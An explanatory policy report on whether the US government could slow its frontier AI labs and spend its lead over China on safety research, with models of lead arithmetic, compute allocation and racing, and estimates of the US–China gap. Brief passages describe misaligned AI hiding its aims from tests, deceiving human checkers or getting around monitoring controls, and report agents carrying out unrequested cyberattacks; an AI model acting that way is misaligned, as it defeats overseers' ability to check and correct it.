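# Slowing AI Unilaterally: How One Government Could Spend a National Lead on Safety

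## What does it mean for a government to spend its AI lead on safety?

The government of the country with the best AI systems spends its lead on safety when it holds its own developers below full speed, uses the time for safety research, and accepts that foreign rivals will gain ground. Some authors call this "burning" the lead. The strategy concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given moment and the companies, or labs, that build them. A lead is the number of months a rival would need, at its current pace, to reach the leader's present capability. In practice the discussion is about the United States and China, and the United States' lead may be short. Axios reported in *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) that a Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier.

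### Why safety work might run out of time

A frontier model is a vast set of numbers, called weights, that a lab produces through training, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training takes compute, the computing power of specialised chips, mostly in large data centres. Labs also need compute to test models, run research experiments and serve customers. Anthropic, the American lab behind the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the nonprofit AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, said in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published that the speed of progress depends heavily on how much compute exists. A slowdown, meaning any rule that keeps frontier development below its maximum speed, can therefore work through compute. Such rules range from a mild cap on research computing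 to a full pause. One policy on Kokotajlo's list would have labs devote 80% of their compute to customers and 20% to research and development.

The argument for slowing down starts with AI systems doing more of the research that improves AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If they also take over proposing experiments, running them and interpreting the results, each generation of systems would speed up work on the next. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. It might fit years of progress into months, a burst known as takeoff or an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo, who uses "takeoff" to mean the full automation of AI research and development, gives the end of 2028 as his median date. Safety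 research would speed up too, as far as AI systems can do it, but the people who must judge whether a system deserves trust would still think at human speed, as would legislators and regulators.

The safety work is mainly alignment, the attempt to give an AI system the aims its developers intend. Kokotajlo thinks a few months of it would not be enough, for several reasons. A capable system with the wrong aims might notice the mismatch and hide it until it no longer needs to, so developers cannot count on tests to expose the failure. Labs may have to stop and redo training runs more than once on the way to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans), and these delays add up. Safety measures may also make each system slower or more expensive to build. He expects the work to take more than a year, and he doubts that human researchers alone would finish in a decade.

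Amodei (2026) is more hopeful in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues for pacing, a deliberate and partial slowdown during which training continues and AI products stay in use. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to show the deception and manipulation that researchers need to study, while today's models are strong enough.

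Many people reject the premise that takeoff is near. CFG's *The future of AI*, a foresight study from a European think tank, sets out five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the AI Futures Project's latest scenario so implausible that he is "not sure where to start". Thezvi expects superintelligence soon, but he grants that anyone who does not should oppose the project's proposals outright, since they have serious downsides.

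### Four plans

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's blog published *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Nick Marsh. It sorts the options into four plans for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Most of the project's staff tentatively agreed with the post. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had proposed an earlier version of the plans that October. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) roughly estimates how much time each plan would leave for safety work.

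| Plan | Who restrains AI development, after Marsh | Time for safety work, after Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China, under an agreement that each side can verify | About 10 years |
| B | A committed US government, without a strong international agreement | 1 to 3 years |
| C | One or more leading companies with some concern about alignment; little government involvement | 2 to 9 months |
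| D | Nobody in charge: the leading company is unconcerned, and a handful of its employees work on the risks | No lead set aside; a small team with limited compute |

Greenblatt's version also has a Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures are his own judgements, and nobody has data to measure such a risk.

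### Plan B, step by step

Plan B is the one that spends a national lead. The US government first builds a lead of at least a year, which would mean extending the current one if the Commerce Department's estimate is about right. The government would coordinate the AI projects that are willing to cooperate and, in Marsh's version, sabotage those that are not, including Chinese ones. It could also deny China advanced chips, guard model weights against theft, or consolidate several labs' staff, models and compute into one project that it owns or directs. Marsh has little confidence in any of these tools. Export controls on chips, for instance, would keep computing power from China, but they would also give China a reason to build up its own chip industry, which would make the controls much less effective.

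Next, the labs build the most capable AI that people can still control. People control a system if monitoring, restricted access and similar measures would stop it from doing serious harm even if its aims were wrong. A weaker system contributes little research, and a stronger one may get around these measures. A government following the plan would need to decide in advance what capability level triggers the slowdown, but Marsh does not specify one.

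Then the controlled systems work on alignment while the rival closes the gap. Advocates hope for something like the workforce Kokotajlo describes, in which a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking at a hundred times human speed, could plausibly solve the problem in a few years. This fits Plan B badly, because a few years is longer than the one-year minimum and because Kokotajlo assumes AI researchers that are already aligned and honest, whereas Plan B's systems are only controllable. Human experts would have to check the work of systems that might have reason to deceive them. Past some level of capability, the experts could no longer check that work in detail, and the project would face a handoff, in which people entrust further AI research, including safety research, to the AI systems themselves.

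### Why a government might manage what one company cannot

A lab that slows down alone can spend only its lead over the next lab, which may well be in the same country. Suppose the leading American company is three months ahead of its closest domestic competitor and eight months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it stops alone, the domestic competitor passes it after three months and development continues. If the government stops every American lab at once, they have eight months before a Chinese lab catches up. Greenblatt likewise gives a concerned company months and a committed government years, although in his scenario the government has also worked to secure that longer lead.

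Labs could try to agree among themselves. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers might halt work when a model proves dangerous, describes four arrangements: a voluntary pause under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor whose findings can halt all the participants, and a legal duty to test models and pause if dangerous capabilities are found. Only the legal duty binds labs that don't want to take part. Agreements between competitors may also violate antitrust law, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination among companies in democratic countries will need government support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts industry leadership for a different reason. He thinks a few unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' money are likely to produce the worst outcomes, and he points out that Anthropic, which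 is preparing to go public, is currently winning that race.

A government's reach is also limited because its rules do not bind Chinese labs. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei accepts that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects could move ahead, which he considers a significant national security risk. He also believes that tighter chip restrictions and better security could widen the lead over the next three to five years. On that view, the democracies would extend their lead while using some of it, which may be why he says pacing is possible without sacrificing the American lead.

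### How the authors rank the plans

Marsh rates Plan A far above Plan B, and Plan B above Plans C and D. He writes that existential risks from AI or human takeover are "at least half as likely" under Plan A as under Plan B, but his argument makes sense only if he means at most half as likely.

Marsh's main complaint about Plan B is that nobody knows how the race would end. The United States might build a decisive advantage and impose its will on China and everyone else. It might hand control to superhuman AI too early in order to get that advantage sooner. China might see either course coming and escalate, possibly to a world war. Or the two countries might still strike a deal, but later, with higher stakes and after years of chip production that inspectors would struggle to trace. Marsh also worries about power at home, since leaders in a race can claim that they need exclusive access to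 the best models for strategic reasons and that transparency would slow the country down.

He gives less argument for preferring Plan B to Plans C and D. He thinks that without government oversight, at least one lab would almost certainly rush towards misaligned superintelligence, while the danger of war with China would not be much smaller. The claim about the labs is plausible given their incentives. But a government racing China also has reasons to rush, and Plan B simply assumes that it will hold back when necessary.

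In December 2025 Marsh considered Plans C and D the most likely and Plan A the least likely. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, nevertheless recommends Plan A, with American and Chinese action delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%, so a second-best plan may well be needed.

The plan letters changed with that scenario, so readers of both documents can easily confuse them. In thezvi's summary of the new list, Plan B is "Fight China", which buys time through sabotage, and Plan C is now "Burn the Lead". Plan D is still the race, and a new Plan S would shut down development. Marsh's Plan B included both sabotage and burning the lead. Marsh's lettering suits the question of unilateral action better because it gives the committed government its own category.

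Kokotajlo has since moved some way towards supporting unilateral action. By July 2026 he thought that the United States should regulate its own labs first and then invite China to match it, because in his view Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress. This can be called drafting, as when a cyclist rides in another's slipstream. Drafting covers everything a follower gains from the leader's work: published ideas, cheaper data, hired staff, theft, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If he is right, slowing the leader also slows the follower, so an eight-month lead would last longer than eight months.

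### The position in September 2026

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, persuaded by AI's growing part in building its own successors and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. His plan begins by giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each lab, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate, followed by governments worldwide. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the pace should slow, while the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. Altman promised evaluators the same access, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither he nor Musk had endorsed the plan in full.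 President Trump refused to slow down. Kumari quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins", and Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, reports that he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Plan B therefore lacked its first requirement, a willing government. In China, the state-run Global Times, which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI development and preserve American hegemony.

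## How much time does a given lead buy?

If Washington used its lead for safety, the time it gained would depend on how fast the rival moved. In the simplest case, which leaves out drafting, the rival is independent and keeps going at its own full speed whatever Washington does.

### The basic arithmetic

Measure progress in months of full-speed work and suppose that both sides have the same full speed. The leader starts L months ahead and then runs at a fraction s of full speed, so s = 0 means a full pause and s = 0.5 means half speed. After t months the leader's position is L + st and the rival's is t. The two are level when

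t = L / (1 − s).

Each month of the slowdown puts the leader 1 − s months behind its full-speed schedule. The rival catches up after L / (1 − s) months, so the total delay is (1 − s) × L / (1 − s) = L months, whatever s is.

A government with a seven-month lead can pause completely for seven months before its rival catches up. If it slows to half speed instead, the rival takes fourteen months to catch up, and the leader makes seven months of progress in that time rather than fourteen. Both policies delay the leader's progress by seven months, so a government can't get more delay from its lead by slowing down more gently.

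The choice of s changes when the delay comes. A seven-month pause puts all of the delay at the start, while half speed spreads the same delay over fourteen months. If the paused labs return to full speed after month seven, they and the half-speed labs will have the same capability at month fourteen.

Half speed gives safety researchers fourteen months before parity, which suits work that is hard to hurry, such as training new staff or watching how a model behaves in use. It also gives them better models along the way. A pause leaves them with the models they had on the first day, which may be too weak to be of much use, but nobody has to live with more dangerous models while it lasts.

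Slowing to half speed is also easier to reverse than stopping. The lead shrinks by only half a month each month, so a government that has misjudged its rival loses less of it before noticing the mistake. Its labs also still have research teams at work and training runs under way, whereas labs that have stopped may need time to restart.

This assumes that both countries have the same full speed, but a lead lasts much longer if the leader is faster. If the leader's full speed is 25% higher than the rival's, a seven-month lead lasts almost nineteen months at half speed and gives more than nine months of delay. At 80% of its full speed, the leader still matches the rival, so the gap never closes. A country with much more compute might therefore be able to slow down a little without losing any of its lead.

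### Why a government needs a reserve

No government knows L exactly. The AI Futures Project estimates the leading country's lead at four to eight months, a range cited by the economist Gan (2026) in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Suppose a government plans an eight-month pause and the true lead is four months. The rival passes it halfway through and is four months ahead by the end. If the government plans a four-month pause and the true lead is eight, it still has four months left and can extend the pause. Overestimating the lead is therefore worse than underestimating it, which makes the midpoint a bad basis for planning. If every value in the range is equally likely, a six-month pause is as likely as not to outlast the lead.

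A cautious government would start from the low end of the estimated lead and subtract a reserve. The reserve has to cover the time labs need to restart, the age of the latest intelligence about the rival, and whatever lead the government still wants at the end. With a two-month reserve, a four-month lead leaves two months to spend, either as a two-month pause or as four months at half speed. If better evidence then shows that the lead was eight months, the government can spend four more. Partial slowdowns leave more time for such evidence to arrive. After four months at half speed, two to six months of lead remain, while a four-month pause could use up the whole lead.

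The AI Futures Project also estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. That is longer than its estimate of the lead, so the project does not think the rival progresses independently of the leader. Gan uses the full year as the time available, so the results below are more generous than simple arithmetic would allow.

### How much safety a year can buy

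Delay is useful only if safety work makes the next systems less dangerous. Gan models one lab during takeoff, the period between AI fully automating software engineering and AI dominating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, takeoff takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are judgements taken from the AI Futures Project. The lab's compute doubles every six months, and the lab normally uses 50% of it for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers.

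The danger in any month has two sources. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability, and it accumulates for as long as the model runs. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model, and its total depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × pace of advance) × e^(−S).

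A slowdown gives the lab more time to build up S before each new model, but it also adds months of state hazard at each level. Which effect is larger depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. With this value, a twelve-month pause at the start cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, the AI Futures Project's guess for the risk under strict regulation. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so if the lab moves all its compute into safety research, it learns only 2.7 times as fast.

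Gan then compares six rules. Five use a full year of lead, and the guaranteed safety share uses none. Each pause starts at its best date.

| Rule | Fall in risk from 75%, in points | Same, if safety research is a quarter as productive | What inspectors must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Pause, with the freed compute moved to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | That capability research stops and safety compute does safety research |
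| Guaranteed safety share, taken from customers | 29.1 | 7.4 | How labs classify their compute; published safety research |
| Cap on research compute plus a guaranteed safety share | 58.6 | 15.3 | How labs classify their compute; published safety research |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 10.5 | Rise of 24.5 | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |
| Capability research must use older models | 6.8 | Rise of 12.1 | Which models the researchers use |

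A year of delay gains anywhere from 7 to 59 points, depending mostly on what labs do with their compute. If a lab uses all of it to serve customers during a pause, it learns about safety at half its usual rate. If it moves the freed compute to safety research, it learns at more than twice its usual rate. This advantage depends on labs labelling their research honestly, though, and safety research is hard to tell from capability research. If a fifth of the safety compute also advances capability, the gain from the second kind of pause falls from 54.8 to 48.7 points.

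Gan's standard setting caps capability research at 7.7% of compute and raises safety research from 5% to 25%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper that uses the same scenario, calculates the effect of the cap alone. If safety research stays at 5%, the cap lowers the risk from 75% to 47%, which is about half the reduction that the two measures achieve together.

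A guaranteed safety share doesn't use up any of the lead if the compute comes from customers, because capability research continues at full speed. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that a version weighted towards the early months cuts the risk from 75% to 51%, while customers lose about two months' worth of services. This looks like a government's natural first step, but customers are not always the better source. According to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, in Gan's model, it is better to take the compute from capability research, which does cause delay.

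The ceiling does badly because it takes effect late. The lab runs at full speed until it reaches the limit in month 13 of 18, then slows down with a dangerous model already running, so state hazard accumulates. The wait is much longer if safety research is weak. At half the assumed productivity, the standard ceiling uses 25 months of lead, and at a quarter it uses 52. At half productivity, the ceiling raises risk by 6.6 points if Gan rescales the danger to keep the full-speed risk at 75%, but lowers it by 5.4 points if he leaves each model's danger unchanged.

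A pause and a cap also have different effects if safety research achieves nothing. The cap and the safety share together then raise the risk by 5.4 points, because the lab spends longer at every level of capability. A year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the lab later moves faster through the most dangerous levels. The lab finishes only about five months late, though a rival could still overtake it in the meantime. The result also assumes that advancing faster does not make each step more dangerous. If it does, the faster progress after a pause could cancel the benefit.

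### Promising limited risk and limited delay

A government might want to promise that risk will stay below a fixed monthly level and that no capability will arrive more than a year late. Gan shows that it can promise both only if it can rule out the possibility that safety research is very unproductive. The ceiling in the scenario is about 5% a month for the whole industry, or 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so the lab must halve it about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17.2 months using unrounded figures. The deadline allows 30 months, the normal 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

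That calculation leaves no compute for building the final model, so Gan also describes a policy that a lab could carry out, which he calls learn-then-replay. For twelve months the lab puts all its compute into safety research. Its compute quadruples in that time, so an eighth of it can then do the capability research that half of it would have done a year earlier. The lab then follows its original path a year late and puts the other seven-eighths into safety. Under this policy the lab keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, far lower than for a lab that waits until it reaches the ceiling.

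A shorter lead makes the promises harder to keep. If the deadline is seven months instead of twelve and the ceiling stays the same, the minimum productivity under Gan's formulas is 69% for any policy and 87% for learn-then-replay. With four months, learn-then-replay needs 103%, so it would fail even if safety research were exactly as productive as Gan assumes. So at the low end of the AI Futures Project's range, the policy works only if the rival actually needs much longer than four months to catch up.

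Learn-then-replay also works only if lessons from early models still protect people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value, the policy again needs more than the assumed productivity, even with a full year. Customers, meanwhile, would receive nothing for 30 months. Gan puts this loss at only 13% of the value of five years' services, because services are worth far more later on, but he assumes that compute keeps doubling regardless. A lab with no sales for that long could hardly pay for the extra compute, so the government would probably have to.

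The 75% starting risk is disputed too. Gan cites a forecasting group's estimate of 25% for an AI takeover by 2100 and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10%. The productivity requirements stay the same if the government lowers the ceiling in proportion to the starting risk. But a year of delay prevents less harm when the starting risk is lower, so a government has less reason to give up its lead for the delay.

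### From racing companies to racing states

These results assume that labs follow the rules, and Gan's companion model of competition shows why they might not do so voluntarily. In it, three equal labs compete for a commercial prize, and each gains from finishing earlier. A catastrophe would destroy all three businesses, but each lab counts only part of the danger that its own speed adds. The labs put half their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would cut capability research to 0.06% of compute, extend the time to finish to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. Gan chose the strength of the competition to reproduce the 50% research share, so the model explains racing but does not independently predict it.

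If one lab alone adopts the 0.06% share, its competitors reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as under the common rule. This supports the case for a government rule that binds every lab in the country.

These numbers apply less well between countries. A common rule for all labs that may delay progress by at most a year leaves a risk of 47%, achieving about two-fifths of the reduction that unlimited delay would bring. That is too optimistic for a state acting alone, because the model contains no foreign labs. A Chinese lab that reached the same capabilities at full speed would add to the danger. The model's estimate that restraining a single lab brings 27% of the benefit doesn't apply to the United States either. A leading country probably accounts for more of the danger than one of three equal labs does, because danger rises steeply with capability.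 Its restraint would achieve more while it stayed ahead, and much less after it lost the lead.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the rival respond. Two firms continuously choose their speeds while a safety threshold rises at a steady fraction g of full speed. Once the more capable firm is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits. If the leader pauses, safety catches up by g months for every month of waiting. If g is one half, a seven-month lead would let safety make up three and a half months before the rival drew level.

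Whether the firms hold back depends on the danger and on what they gain from being ahead. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them, and λ a measure of the danger from racing. A pattern is stable if neither firm gains by departing from it alone. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and universal racing is not. Between the two values, both are stable.

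That middle range is awkward for a government acting unilaterally. In one example, a firm with a small lead slows down, its rival catches up, and both then proceed at a safe pace permanently. With the same payoffs but a rival that always races, the leader loses its advantage and gains only a brief period of safety. Its payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. Slowing down benefits the leader only if the rival also slows down after catching up, and the payoffs alone don't determine whether it will.

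Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they do not model states. A government may care about its citizens' lives as well as profits, which would make restraint more attractive, but the prospect of military dominance could make racing more attractive. Both firms in the model also have the same top speed, so a leader that gives up its advantage cannot regain it later by moving faster than its rival, but a country with more compute might be able to.

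Secrecy is likely to be a bigger problem between states than between firms. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can see each other's models only some months after development. A firm that cheats gains (1 − g) months of lead for every month before its rival finds out, so with g at one half, a six-month lag gains it three months. In the middle range, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough, although in sufficiently dangerous conditions it can survive any lag. Placing outside evaluators in the labs could shorten the lag, but the American government can do this only in American companies, not in Chinese ones.

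## How far ahead of China is the United States?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best publicly available American models four to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Plan B requires a lead of at least a year, and no current measurement shows one that long.

The United States may be further ahead in other ways. Its labs have unreleased models, it has several times as much compute as China, and its AI companies earn far more. A slowdown would affect these advantages differently. If American labs stopped research for six months, Chinese labs might catch up on models, but the United States would still have its chips, and businesses could keep using them.

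### Released models

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch measures the gap as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. In data up to December 2025, the gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, and never fell below four months.

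The American and British governments run their own tests. The Commerce Department's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields, estimated its overall ability and compared the result with American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same approach on a Chinese model released that June. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has estimated how far behind open-weight models are, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports the institute's figures in an article on hacking tests. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the most advanced American models are closed, so this lag is a rough guide to how far behind China is.

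| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models on Epoch's index | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models on the same index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the American models it matches | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
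| UK AISI, in The Decoder | By July 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | Cited by Gan in 2026 | The leading country and its rival | 4 to 8 months |

A single index can give different estimates of the gap in months. The open-weight gap of four months corresponds to 8 index points, but Epoch AI also finds that the frontier advances by 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress. Scores rise in jumps as labs release new models, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the count starts with the last American model that was no better than the model being compared or the first that was better.

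All the gaps in the table measure how long ago American models had the ability that Chinese models have now. A government deciding how long to slow down also needs a forecast of when China will match today's best American model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), estimated both after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. It found K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. It also forecast that Chinese models would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April launch, with a 90% range of roughly nine to 14 months. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave just under nine months. The forecasts are more useful for this decision, but they assume that past trends continue, and they rely on the blogger's own estimate of Mythos's score because Epoch had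 not published one.

In late 2026, one estimate showed the American lead shrinking, while a later projection suggested it could grow. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the lead at a record low of 3%, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). By late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation.

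### How 3% can mean several months

The best-known percentage for the American lead is 2.7%, from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites it as a reason for American anxiety. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) traces the figure to Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. In March 2026, the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464.

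The percentage gap between such scores means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, no ranking would change, but the gap would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6%. On a standard rating scale, a 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. This advantage is real but small, and people's preferences may not reflect how well a model does long, difficult work.

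Another problem with the 3% from Bloomberg Intelligence is that it comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. When both models can solve most of the tasks in a test, their scores have little room to differ. CAISI instead assigns every model an ability and every task a difficulty, and the odds of success depend on the difference. A 400-point advantage multiplies the odds by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so by this measure GPT-5.5's odds of success on any task are about 14 times as high.

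The same difference in ability can produce a large gap in scores on hard tasks and a small one on easy tasks. If DeepSeek's model solves a hard task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If DeepSeek's model solves an easy task 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 can lead by less than five points. CAISI's results fit this pattern. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%.

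Private tests also make it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them specifically. V4 Pro looked about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because it chose its tests before it saw the results, although as an American government agency it is not neutral either.

### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

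Kimi K3 is the best evidence for people who think China has caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means programming what users see on a website. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who thinks K3 has overturned the "conventional wisdom" that the gap is six to eight months. On a popular index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 puts K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, and the Chinese trend overtakes the American one in late 2027.

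K3 compares less well with American models in cyberattacks and serious mathematics. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, none of which covered either field. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, K3 did worse than an OpenAI model that was seven months old. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28. In another test, K3 did not take full control of the target software in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. K3 did complete the network attack once in ten attempts, so it can still do harm.

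China may therefore be weeks behind in making web pages and several months behind in mathematics and hacking. The skills that speed up AI research matter most for a slowdown, and K3 has at least one worrying result in them. According to scaling01, it is level with Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level code that makes AI experiments run efficiently on chips. Kernel writing is only a small part of AI research, but a government that relied on an average across all tests could overestimate its lead in these skills.

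### Models that labs have not released

Release dates probably understate the American lead, because American labs wait longer before releasing their best models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article in an AI newsletter, says that Z.ai likely releases models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. It adds that the American labs very likely have far better models internally. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, adds two months to the seven-month average to account for this delay, which gives a lead of about nine months. Both estimates of the delay are informed guesses, since outsiders rarely learn when a lab finished a model.

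Mythos Preview is an exception, because Anthropic's staff had access to a version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch. Counting from that date lengthens the 11-month forecast for China to slightly more than 12 months. This is the closest any recent central estimate comes to Plan B's minimum, but it may be too high. The February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic launched, and the forecast still uses release dates for the Chinese models, whose developers could also have better unreleased models.

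The public gap can also shrink without any Chinese progress. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns. A cancelled model never appears in a comparison of released models, even if OpenAI's researchers use it every day. More safety testing could also make China seem to catch up. A government that used its lead for safety would therefore need to know how good its labs' internal models were, as well as the released ones.

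### Compute

The American advantage in compute is much larger than the gap between models suggests, but published ratios differ widely. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research group Forethought, puts the ratio between the two countries as a whole at about 9 to 1. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts it at about 16 to 1, but according to ChinaTalk, IFP compares only the top labs in each country and includes compute that Chinese labs rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* presents 16 to 1 as a ratio between the countries, which is probably a simplification.

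Both figures could be right if leading labs control a larger share of the compute in the United States than in China. Suppose the United States has 90 units of compute and China has 10. If the top American labs use 80% of their country's total and the top Chinese labs use 45% of theirs, they have 72 and 4.5 units, a ratio of 16 to 1. These shares are illustrative, but a national ratio of 9 to 1 fits IFP's figure only if the American labs' share is nearly twice that of the Chinese labs.

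Parrack also estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. This is harder to reconcile with the 16 to 1 ratio between the two groups of labs, because the two ratios would match if each country had the same number of comparable labs. The United States may have more large labs, or the analysts may have used different data.

The lead that the compute advantage should produce depends heavily on which ratio is used. IFP calculates from past trends that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months if China gained nothing from American work. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time, it adds a little over three months. A 3.5-fold advantage would then produce a lead of about six months, roughly the measured lead.

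Parrack converts compute into research speed instead. Running ten times as many experiments makes research less than ten times as fast, because some work has to wait for earlier results. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold compute advantage makes an American lab about 1.9 times as fast as an equally capable Chinese one. The American lab could then run at just over half its full speed without losing ground. So although Parrack accepts that the lead in models is only a few months, he thinks the United States has room to slow down. His conclusion depends on the United States keeping its advantage in chips and on the 1.9 figure, which is an estimate of how much extra compute will speed up research.

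### Use across the economy

A country can also lead by using AI more, even if its models are no better. Parrack argues that if both countries' models were equally capable, having nine times China's compute would let the United States run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and military. The advantage could be greater during a slowdown. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else.

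American companies also have more revenue, users and investment. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. The chatbot from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's major companies.

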